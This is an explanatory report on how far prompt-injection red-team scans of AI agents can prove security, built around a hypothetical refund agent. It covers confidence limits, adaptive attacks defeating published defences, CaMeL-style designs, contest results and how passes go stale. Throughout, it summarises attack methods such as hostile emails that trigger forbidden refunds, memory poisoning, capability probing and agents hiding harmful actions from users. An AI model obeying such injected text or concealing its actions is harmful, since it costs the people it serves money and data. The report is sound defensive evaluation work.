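If an attack gets a forbidden refund out of the staging agent and testers can reproduce it from a clean start, the tested configuration has a weakness, even if every other attack fails. A clean scan, in which no attack succeeds, can't prove that the configuration has no weakness, because the next attack might work. But testers can calculate how high the success rate could be before a clean result would become unlikely.

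### The upper limit after no successes

Suppose every attack has the same probability of success, *p*, and the attacks are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

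| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A limit of 1% means that if the success rate were 1% or more, a scan of 300 attacks would come out clean no more than about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 1%, or that there is a 95% chance that the rate is lower.

For the refund agent, 1% is a weak limit because a stranger can send fifty emails. For the chance of at least one forbidden refund to be only 5%, the success rate per email has to be about 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 attacks, all of which fail.

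The judge matters here too. If it notices only half of the real successes, the true limit is twice the calculated one.

### When the attacks are not independent

Suppose the 3,000 attacks are rewordings of 30 techniques, 100 for each. If rewording doesn't affect whether a technique works, the testers have really run 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. This could easily happen with automated attacks, since He and colleagues found that two trained attackers mostly reworded old techniques. Even the 9.5% limit holds only if the 30 techniques are a fair sample of all the techniques an attacker might use.

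Most scans fall between these extremes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey research:

*effective number of attacks = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

Here *m* is the number of attacks per technique, and ρ measures how closely the results within a technique agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 3,000 attacks, 100 per technique and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number of attacks is about 275 and the limit rises to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the dependence directly.

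Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean scan, because every result is the same. They have to take ρ from an earlier scan in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a pessimistic value.

In an adaptive attack, each attempt depends on the response to the last one, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. If twenty independent campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 14% per campaign, however many emails each one sent.

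### When the attacker chooses the attack

The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the scan. A real attacker doesn't choose attacks at random, so the sampled attacks can't be used to calculate a limit on his success rate. Suppose one in 100,000 of the emails a scan might generate would succeed. A scan of 3,000 emails would include no successful email 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can send it every day and succeed almost every time.

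The result of a scan can depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon on 100 scenarios with different attacker models. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash did not succeed in any scenario within 150 attempts. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on each attacker's per-scenario success rate is about 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon wrote the attacks, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

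All of these tests used the same target, but the 3% limit was correct for attackers like the two Flash models and badly wrong for a stronger one. The researchers switched off the protections outside the model and used harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals, so these aren't failure rates for Google's finished products.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test:

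- The test has enough trials to separate a real difference from chance.
- Its inputs represent those the system will meet in use.
- Its result holds beyond the particular inputs tested.

The rule of three deals only with the first. For the same condition, Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours one success rate over another. The comparison is between an unacceptable rate and an acceptable one, which most of her examples set at half the unacceptable rate:

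*likelihood ratio = [(1 − unacceptable rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ*

If the unacceptable failure rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 458 clean trials in a row are ten times as likely at the acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is still half the unacceptable one, getting the same ratio takes 4,602 trials when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. A clean test of a given size is therefore weaker evidence about rarer failures. The calculation also compares only two rates. The 458 clean trials are good evidence for 0.5% over 1%, but 0.5% may still be far too high for an agent that pays out money.

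Under the formula, a single successful attack can favour either the higher or the lower of two success rates, depending on how large the rates are. In a test of 520 trials, rates of 1% and 0.5% predict about 5 and 3 successes, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favours the higher rate, and does so more strongly than a clean result would favour the lower one. Kaur puts the crossover for a test of this size at about 0.13%. Whichever rate it favours, the one success is still a fault to fix.

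Kaur then applied these calculations to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 items, mostly collections of harmful requests for chatbots. If a model's true failure rate were 1%, seven of the eight would each come out clean less than 5% of the time. At 0.1%, the widely used AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would come out clean 59% of the time, and the largest suite 12%. Kaur assumed these failure rates and treated the items as independent, so the results reflect each suite's size, not its quality.

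Published results often leave out the numbers that readers would need to do this. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. It comes from the model card for Claude 2, which reports failures on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses failed. The newest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't cover the injection results that developers publish now.

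A clean result is also stronger evidence if the testers know their method finds faults when they exist. Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the weakness, such as a copy of the refund agent without its limit on total refunds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, however. The method must also distinguish unacceptable agents from acceptable ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptable agents and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable agent as with an unacceptable one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable agents, perhaps by provoking trivial violations, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a method can distinguish between them.

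### Twelve defences that passed their first tests

A defence can pass a test because the attacks are weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of adaptive attack: those guided by the model's internal calculations, trained by reinforcement learning, refined by a language model's search, or written by people in a contest. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

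They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, allowing up to 800 queries for each. The table compares it with a single fixed attack from AgentDojo:

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack → search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack → search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
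| Protect AI | Filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags repeated tool calls | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show how a clean test can make a defence look more effective than it is. The fixed attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence. A developer who added PromptGuard and then ran the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score, but the search succeeded just as often with PromptGuard as without it.

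The other five defences also failed. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning beat StruQ, another trained defence, in every case tested. Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, failed every time. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, two defences meant to stop users from getting harmful answers.

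These figures overstate how much adaptation helps, because the fixed attack got one attempt and the search got up to 800. The search also received feedback that a customer wouldn't see, such as a filter's confidence score. But it rarely needed all 800 attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 to 46 queries to succeed, depending on the defence. A stranger could make that many attempts by sending fifty emails, though he would learn less from each.

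People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios also beat the search, succeeding in 75%.

Some of the defences reduced the attack success rate, but they often made the agent worse at its ordinary work. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it in place, Gemini's completion of ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. A later retest in *MINE* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, found that MELON kept attack success low on two sets of reading questions only by discarding the documents the model needed. The model's accuracy on those questions fell to 9.8% and 0.86%.

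Later studies also find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but they differ on the size of the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. Switching to the adaptive attack raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, although the starting rates were higher.

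Newer commercial models are also harder to attack. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with Google's external protections on. Their attacker succeeded in six scenarios within 25 queries, and a publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in two.

Controls in ordinary code have done better than defences that depend on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to test nine arrangements of defences protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three, which would put the upper limit on the filter's leak rate at 0.02%, doesn't apply here because the attacks built on one another.

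### Is red teaming security theatre?

Some critics call AI red teaming security theatre, meaning testing that reassures people without making anything safer. The retests are good evidence for this view. A developer could have bought a filter, run a well-known set of attacks, reported a success rate of zero and remained almost as vulnerable as before. If the report omits the number of attacks, the kind of attacker and the method of judging, outsiders can't tell that the system is still vulnerable.

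Kaur disputes the related view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A few hundred clean trials can rule out a high failure rate for the kind of input tested. A developer can calculate before testing what a clean result would show and, if that is too little, make the test larger or claim less.

Red teaming also has an older purpose that doesn't depend on a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers traditionally used it to learn a system's weaknesses and which attacks reach them. When NVIDIA's team copied credentials out of an agent, for example, the developer learned what to fix. Even Nasr and colleagues, whose results most undermined earlier claims, want more testing by people and stronger automated attacks. They also think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

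Practitioners also value scans for comparing versions, but this can take more attacks than they expect. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 independent trials of each version. With 520 trials, the chance is 23%. Small scans can still detect large changes, such as an update that disables the rule check.

Calling a scan security theatre is fair when a developer presents a clean result as proof of security, but not when the scan finds an unguarded gift card tool and the developer fixes it.

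### Checking every case instead of a sample

All of these limits come from testing a sample. When a rule check is written in ordinary code, testers can sometimes try every case. For example, a refund from $0.01 to $1,000 can be any of 100,000 amounts. Each can go to the original card or another one, with or without staff approval, so there are 400,000 cases. A program can run the rule check on all of them and compare each decision with the written policy. If every decision matches, the check makes no mistakes on those cases, and the testers don't need a confidence limit.

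Sequences of refunds are too numerous for this. Six refunds, each of any amount up to $1,000, can occur in 10³⁰ combinations. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every combination. Suppose the rule check allows a refund only if the amount is positive and the order's running total, including the new refund, is at most $500. It then adds the refund to the total. The proof has two steps:

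1. The total starts at $0, which is within the limit.
2. If the total is within the limit before a refund, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the check would otherwise have blocked the refund.

The total therefore never exceeds $500, no matter what the model requests or how often. This limit holds under any attack on the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

But the proof covers only the rule, so the money is safe only if the real system matches it. Every payment, including gift cards, has to go through the check, and the check has to test and update the total in one uninterrupted step so that simultaneous refunds can't both pass against the same total. The check also has to reject negative amounts. Otherwise it might record a refund of −$400 that the payment service ignores, making room for another $400. The proof also can't show that $500 is a sensible limit.

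Some policies govern the order of events, such as a rule that staff must approve a payment before it is made. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order and time, to check an agent's plan before the plan runs. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design whose own policies cover one moment at a time.

### Designs that restrict the agent whatever the model outputs

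CaMeL separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. In the refund agent, it might work like this:

1. A planning model sees the shop's instructions but not the customer's email. It writes a short program: read the email, look up the order, issue a refund, send a reply.
2. A second model reads the email and returns only the details the program asks for, such as the order number. It can't call tools or change the program.
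3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the shop's policy before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that looks up another customer's address, because the program is already written. But the email can still supply a false value, such as someone else's order number, so the policy has to check that the order belongs to the sender.

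Nasr and colleagues left designs like this out of their retest because, in most of their scenarios, the attack could not influence the plan. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It also used almost three times as much text.

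The guarantee weakens if a model chooses the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes an agent whose policy limits the actions it can generate. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed before the attack, but when a language model selected it, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios, though in none of the other three settings.

Progent, another system that checks tool calls against rules, also lets a model write and update the rules. Narisetty and colleagues targeted that model with injections meant to persuade it to permit a malicious call. Progent had cut the average success rate of an ordinary attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and this adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The result is weak evidence that Progent is secure, because the researchers tried one handwritten attack on one small model, and disguising the instruction may have made the agent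 less likely to follow it. They also build security tools of this kind. With Progent, completion of ordinary tasks under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

Even a sound design leaves some attacks uncovered. According to *SoK* (2026), CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct, and individually permitted flows of data can still combine into a harmful one. Information can also leak through side channels, meaning signals other than the data itself. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated such a leak using an error the attacker deliberately triggers. Controls on actions also don't prevent an injection from making the agent write a misleading summary, because the harm is in the text.

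The hardest tasks to protect are those in which untrusted text has to influence the action. CaMeL can require the user's approval for such actions, but this has the usual weaknesses of human approval. The refund agent's main job is one of these tasks because the agent has to rely on the customer's story about the kettle. A proven limit can cap the loss on each order at $500, but the testers still have to send the agent false stories to find out how often one gets a payment below the cap.

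## Why do earlier passes become stale?

A pass applies to one version of an agent, tested against one set of attacks at one time. It loses value when developers change the agent, when attackers find new methods, and when developers tune their defences to the test. Each cause affects different results, so testers rarely have to repeat every test.

### The agent changes

Developers switch models, reword instructions, add tools, change limits and connect new sources of data, and an earlier result may no longer hold if it depended on something they changed. When testers feed 400,000 refunds straight into the refund agent's rule check, no model takes part, so the result still holds after a switch to a new model, but not after a change to the refund limit. The share of hostile emails that lead the agent to attempt a forbidden refund depends on the model, the instructions and the tool descriptions,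 so a change to any of them puts that figure in doubt.

Newer models often resist old attacks better, but the improvement can be uneven. In July 2026, Anthropic compared four of its models under the same attacks, without extra safeguards. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on:

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
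|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Graphical interface (14 scenarios) | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% |
| Browser (129 scenarios) | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% |

Moving from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have cut the coding rate by more than 90% but hardly changed the browser rate. Moving from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 would have raised the browser rate from under 1% to almost 30%. Sometimes a new version is worse than the one it replaces. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent.

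A new control can weaken an agent too. By September, Anthropic was testing its models with a classifier that aims to prevent misuse by intercepting risky cybersecurity requests, which it can send to the older Opus 4.8. The coding attacker and the 40 scenarios appear to be the same as in July. The classifier never rerouted Sonnet 5's requests, and that model's attack success rate stayed at 0.3%. For Opus 5, the older model answered 57% of the requests, and the success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The likeliest reason is that rerouting gave attackers an easier target, since Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap between its models on this test to rerouting.

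Even a default setting can invalidate a result. Gray Swan, which ran these coding tests, found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, because it was on in the newer models unless the tester explicitly set the option.

### Attackers change

A pass can also become stale when the agent stays the same but attackers improve. Gray Swan trained a new version of its coding attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47% against Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, where the new version succeeded at least once in every scenario. When a safeguard inspected tool results before Opus 5 acted on them, the rate still rose from 0.39% to 18.21%.

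The attacker practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so these figures don't estimate what happens to real users. Anthropic treats the result as a stress test. Rerouting also complicates the Opus 5 figures, which makes Sonnet 5 the cleaner comparison. Even with these limits, the increase from 0.3% to 19.47% is too large to ignore.

The old 0.3% is still correct for the old attacker, but it is no longer a good guide to what a well-equipped attacker can do. Results for controls written in ordinary code are much less likely to become stale, because a more persuasive email doesn't change what the code allows.

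### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Arena, a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The attacker filled one gap in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code file or a web page, and the agent then had one turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

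The success rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude the four in a pilot round. They range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents using a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). General ability was a poor guide to security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

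The headline rates understate the risk to a shop because they count a harmful action only when the agent's reply also met certain rules. A forbidden $900 refund costs the shop $900 even if the agent mentions it to the customer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the rules for the reply. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

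#### Why the successes kept coming

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that, for every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau. If participants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the growth would have slowed.

That doesn't mean people kept discovering new techniques at the same pace. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words in a winning attack and win again. One person used a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and got 63 very similar successes across 21 scenarios and nine models. Some models' lines became steeper around the time participants found templates like this. Overall, the 50 busiest participants were responsible for about 88% of the activity.

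The straight lines show how much a pass depends on when the testers stop. A shop could pass a small scan in January and lose money in February to the same kind of attack, only because people made more attempts.

#### A permissive test, with some restrictions

Unlike most attackers, participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked for providers' extra filters to be turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

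That bound doesn't apply directly to the refund agent, because the contest didn't test attacks that develop over several turns and didn't count most harmful actions that an agent openly reported. The rates are more useful for comparing the 13 models than for predicting losses.

#### Which attacks work on another model

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks tend to transfer from robust models to weaker ones, but not the other way.

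When a developer moves to a stronger model, most of the attacks that worked on the old one will probably fail, but that is little evidence of how the new model will handle attacks designed for it. If the developer moves to a cheaper, weaker model, many of the old attacks will probably keep working, and some that used to fail will start to succeed.

The reruns include one pair of successive versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on which the attacks worked 45% and 16% of the time. The set favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks came from successes against the older one and none from successes against the newer. But even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would still have worked on it about 37% of the time, so most of the improvement against these attacks is real.

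#### When a successful attack fails the second time

When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, a share similar to that on some much weaker models. Each attack got only one try per model in the contest, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

Testers can easily mistake this variation for a repair. Suppose an attack works half the time and the developer's fix does nothing. If the developer reruns the attack once, it will still fail half the time, and the developer will think the problem is solved. Five reruns will all fail only about 3% of the time. Likewise, an attack that failed once in January might have worked on the next try.

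### What a year added to Microsoft's list

New kinds of agent also give attackers new ways in. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, records a year of such changes. The company's AI Red Team had published its first list in April 2025, relying largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The new version adds seven categories:

- **Supply-chain compromise:** an outside plugin, tool or prompt template contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
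- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task steer the agent towards a different goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and another agent believes it.
- **Visual attacks:** a screen contains instructions that a person wouldn't notice but an agent reads.
- **Session contamination:** information planted early in a session biases the agent's later decisions.
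- **Plugin and MCP abuse:** an attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, or a similar system. One malicious server might override the instructions of a trusted one.
- **Capability disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it needs approval.

Microsoft gives four reasons for the update. Free agent software spread before security teams were ready. MCP became a standard, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in related software in 2025. Agents that operate graphical interfaces moved from research into production. Finally, the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents and could check its earlier predictions.

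Not all seven new categories are new kinds of attack. The first list covered goal hijacking under agent compromise, and the MCP category updates an older one about compromised functions. Microsoft says its operational evidence justified all the additions, but the post describes specific findings from engagements for only two, session contamination and capability disclosure.

Session contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked suspicious. Capability disclosure often required only asking the agent how it worked, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on the answer. For example, if a refund agent tells a customer that staff review only refunds above $100, the customer can avoid review by keeping each claim at $100 or less.

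The other findings from engagements concern failures already on the first list. The red team bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. Indirect injection was the most reliable way in, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning, since one successful injection can leave a false note that affects many later sessions. Microsoft reports these patterns as frequent but gives no counts, so readers can't calculate rates.

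An old scan's results still apply to the categories it tested if the agent hasn't changed, but any claim that the scan covered all known ways to attack an agent goes out of date. For example, a January scan may have sent thousands of emails but never tested an attack that changes a tool's description.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Microsoft also describes malicious activity around OpenClaw, free agent software that launched in January 2026. Investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. More than 1,800 installations were leaking keys and other credentials within a week of launch.

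This is good evidence that criminals are targeting people who run agents, but weaker evidence about prompt injection. A plugin that steals passwords may be ordinary malware that doesn't rely on prompt injection, and a leaking installation hasn't necessarily been robbed. Microsoft doesn't say how many people installed the plugins or lost anything. Victims would probably underreport injections, since the Arena's successful attacks usually left the user with an ordinary-looking reply.

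A clean scan of the shop's system in January covers only the versions of outside components present then, so it doesn't cover an update that a supplier publishes in February, even if the shop's own developers change nothing.

### The test wears out

Developers use known attacks to improve their models, so a test can become easier to pass without the agent becoming much safer. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Another perfect score would have revealed little about the next model.

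The Arena's organisers expected the same problem. They shared attack data with developers to help them train better defences, but held some back for later tests. They also planned new contests every quarter. A benchmark from the first quarter of 2026 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the version Anthropic reported had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models.

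Opus 5 did worse on the second, larger version of the benchmark, where the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0% on the first. The added attacks probably explain most of the increase. The September tests also included rerouting to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic found no sign that rerouting weakened the two other models it checked on this benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, at 1.0%. The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

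Even these newer results favour models that came after the contests. Anthropic leaves out models that took part because, it explains, they usually do worse on the benchmark, as participants wrote attacks specifically for them. A low score shows that a model resists recent attacks written for other models, but a contest aimed at the new model might find more attacks that work.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how much a collection of old attacks can miss. The researchers tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, starting each time with an existing injection. The original text worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When software revised the text for up to 64 attempts in all, the success rates rose to 30.66% for Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra attempts alone.

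Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker wanted a particular answer, but on only 7.90% of tasks where the agent had to change something in an application. The lower figure is the closer match for the shop, because issuing a refund is a change of this kind.

Old attacks are still worth keeping in the test set. If one succeeds, the agent has a fault, even if many other models resist it. Rerunning them is also an easy way to notice that a fix has stopped working. But once developers have tuned an agent to a set of attacks, passing that set is poor evidence that the agent will resist others.

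### How quickly does a pass lose value?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how quickly a pass becomes stale. The closest evidence instead concerns how long attacks keep working. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks on chatbots found with Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 after small changes, but the researchers didn't measure how often. Anthropic says browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the extra safeguards are off.

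To measure decay directly, testers would have to keep one agent unchanged and attack it every few months with the best methods then available, using the same number of attempts each time. Gray Swan's tests with two coding attackers come close to this, but two results are too few to establish a rate of decay or to show whether the rise from 0.3% to 19.47% reflects months of gradual progress or one good training run.

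A pass is unlikely to go stale gradually. An agent might resist attacks for months, then become vulnerable the day someone publishes an attack template that works on it. Treating a pass as valid for 90 days may make planning easier, but no measurement supports 90 days over 30 or 180.

### The refund agent from January to May

Suppose the refund agent passes its scan in January. In March, the shop adds a tool that opens documents linked in customers' emails, such as a courier's damage report. In May, the shop switches to a new model. The rule check, its policy and the payment tools stay the same.

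| January result | After the new tool in March | After the new model in May |
|---|---|---|
| The rule check decided all 400,000 single refunds correctly | Still counts | Still counts |
| Refunds on one order can't total more than $500 | Still counts if the new tool can't make payments | Still counts |
| The rule check blocks refunds when it crashes or times out | Still counts | Still counts |
| Testers found every account the agent could use to pay someone | Check the new tool's account | The March check still counts |
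| No hostile email led to an attempted forbidden refund | In doubt | No longer counts |
| No reply or web request leaked another customer's address | No longer counts | No longer counts |
| False damage claims rarely succeeded | No longer counts | No longer counts |
| The agent completed almost all honest requests | In doubt | No longer counts |

The email result is in doubt in March even though the shop hasn't changed how the agent handles emails. Every request to the model now includes the new tool's description, and having a tool available can change what a model refuses. Testers can rerun a sample of the January emails to see whether the results have changed. The leak result is more clearly out of date, because the agent can now open links from customers, which is another way for data to get out. False claims need new tests because customers can now support them with forged reports.

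Linked documents also need their own row in the test matrix. January's results can't fill any of that row because the agent couldn't open linked documents then.

In May, the testers should run each of January's attacks several times, including the ones that failed, because the new model may be vulnerable to attacks the old one resisted. Any success would be useful evidence of a fault. If every attack failed, that would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the testers wrote those attacks for the old model. So they also need new attacks that adapt to the new model.

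The May scan should also cover the agent's memory. Between March and May, the old model read documents from strangers, and one of those strangers could have planted a false note in memory about a customer's preferred card. A scan that starts with an empty memory would miss it.

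## When should scans run, and what result should block a release?

Testers should scan an agent when it changes, when someone reports a new attack, and when a set time has passed since the last scan. A release gate then blocks deployment until the results meet stated requirements. Repeating every test after every edit would be slow and expensive, so the amount of testing should depend on what prompted the scan.

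### A schedule for the refund agent

Every change to the refund agent should trigger a short set of regression tests, which check that previously fixed faults haven't come back. A full scan should also follow any change that replaces the model, adds a tool or data source, widens the agent's permissions, or alters which payments the rule check sees. Rewording an instruction usually needs only the regression tests, unless they show that the agent behaves differently.

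When someone publishes a new attack, testers should adapt it to the agent and try it on staging within a few days. The agent is already live, so there is no release to block. If the attack works, the shop can switch off the affected tool or send every refund to staff until it has a fix.

A passing scan expires after three months because changes such as a supplier's update or better attack software can happen without the shop noticing. The three months are a judgement, since nobody has measured how fast a pass loses value. Twice a year, people also attack the agent without a fixed list of attacks, and each attack they discover becomes a regression test.

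| Test | When it runs | Agent runs each time | Times a year | Model cost a year | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Every change | 600 | 100 | $6,000 | 10 |
| Check of a reported attack | Within days of the report | 300 | 24 | $720 | 12 |
| Full scan | Before a major release, and at least every three months | 10,600 | 6 | $6,360 | 18 |
| Open-ended red teaming | Every six months | Varies | 2 | Not counted | 20 |

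The regression tests repeat 40 old attacks ten times each and add 200 honest requests. They also run all 400,000 single refunds through the rule check, which costs almost nothing because it doesn't use a model. For a reported attack, testers write 25 versions for each of the 12 cells in the original test matrix. The full scan allows ten attempts at each of that matrix's 960 attacks and adds 1,000 honest requests.

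The costs are invented but plausible. Each run costs $0.10 for the agent, the attacker model and the judge combined, and a day of staff time costs $800. The year's 130,800 runs cost about $13,000 and the 60 staff days cost $48,000, so halving the number of runs would cut the total by only about a tenth. If each run cost $1, the runs would cost more than the staff time.

The shop should also compare this bill of about $61,000 with what it could lose. If it received 20 hostile emails a month and every one stole $95, it would lose $22,800 a year. The full schedule makes sense only if losses could grow well beyond that, for example if someone shared a successful attack email online, or if the shop highly values keeping its customers' addresses private. Otherwise, it would do better to test less, perhaps after giving the agent less power.

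### Microsoft's guidance on new agents

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* recommends that every new agent pass a red-teaming scan before it moves from staging to production. The development team submits the results to a security review team. If the scan finds a vulnerability above a set severity, the agent stays out of production until the developers fix it and run the scan again.

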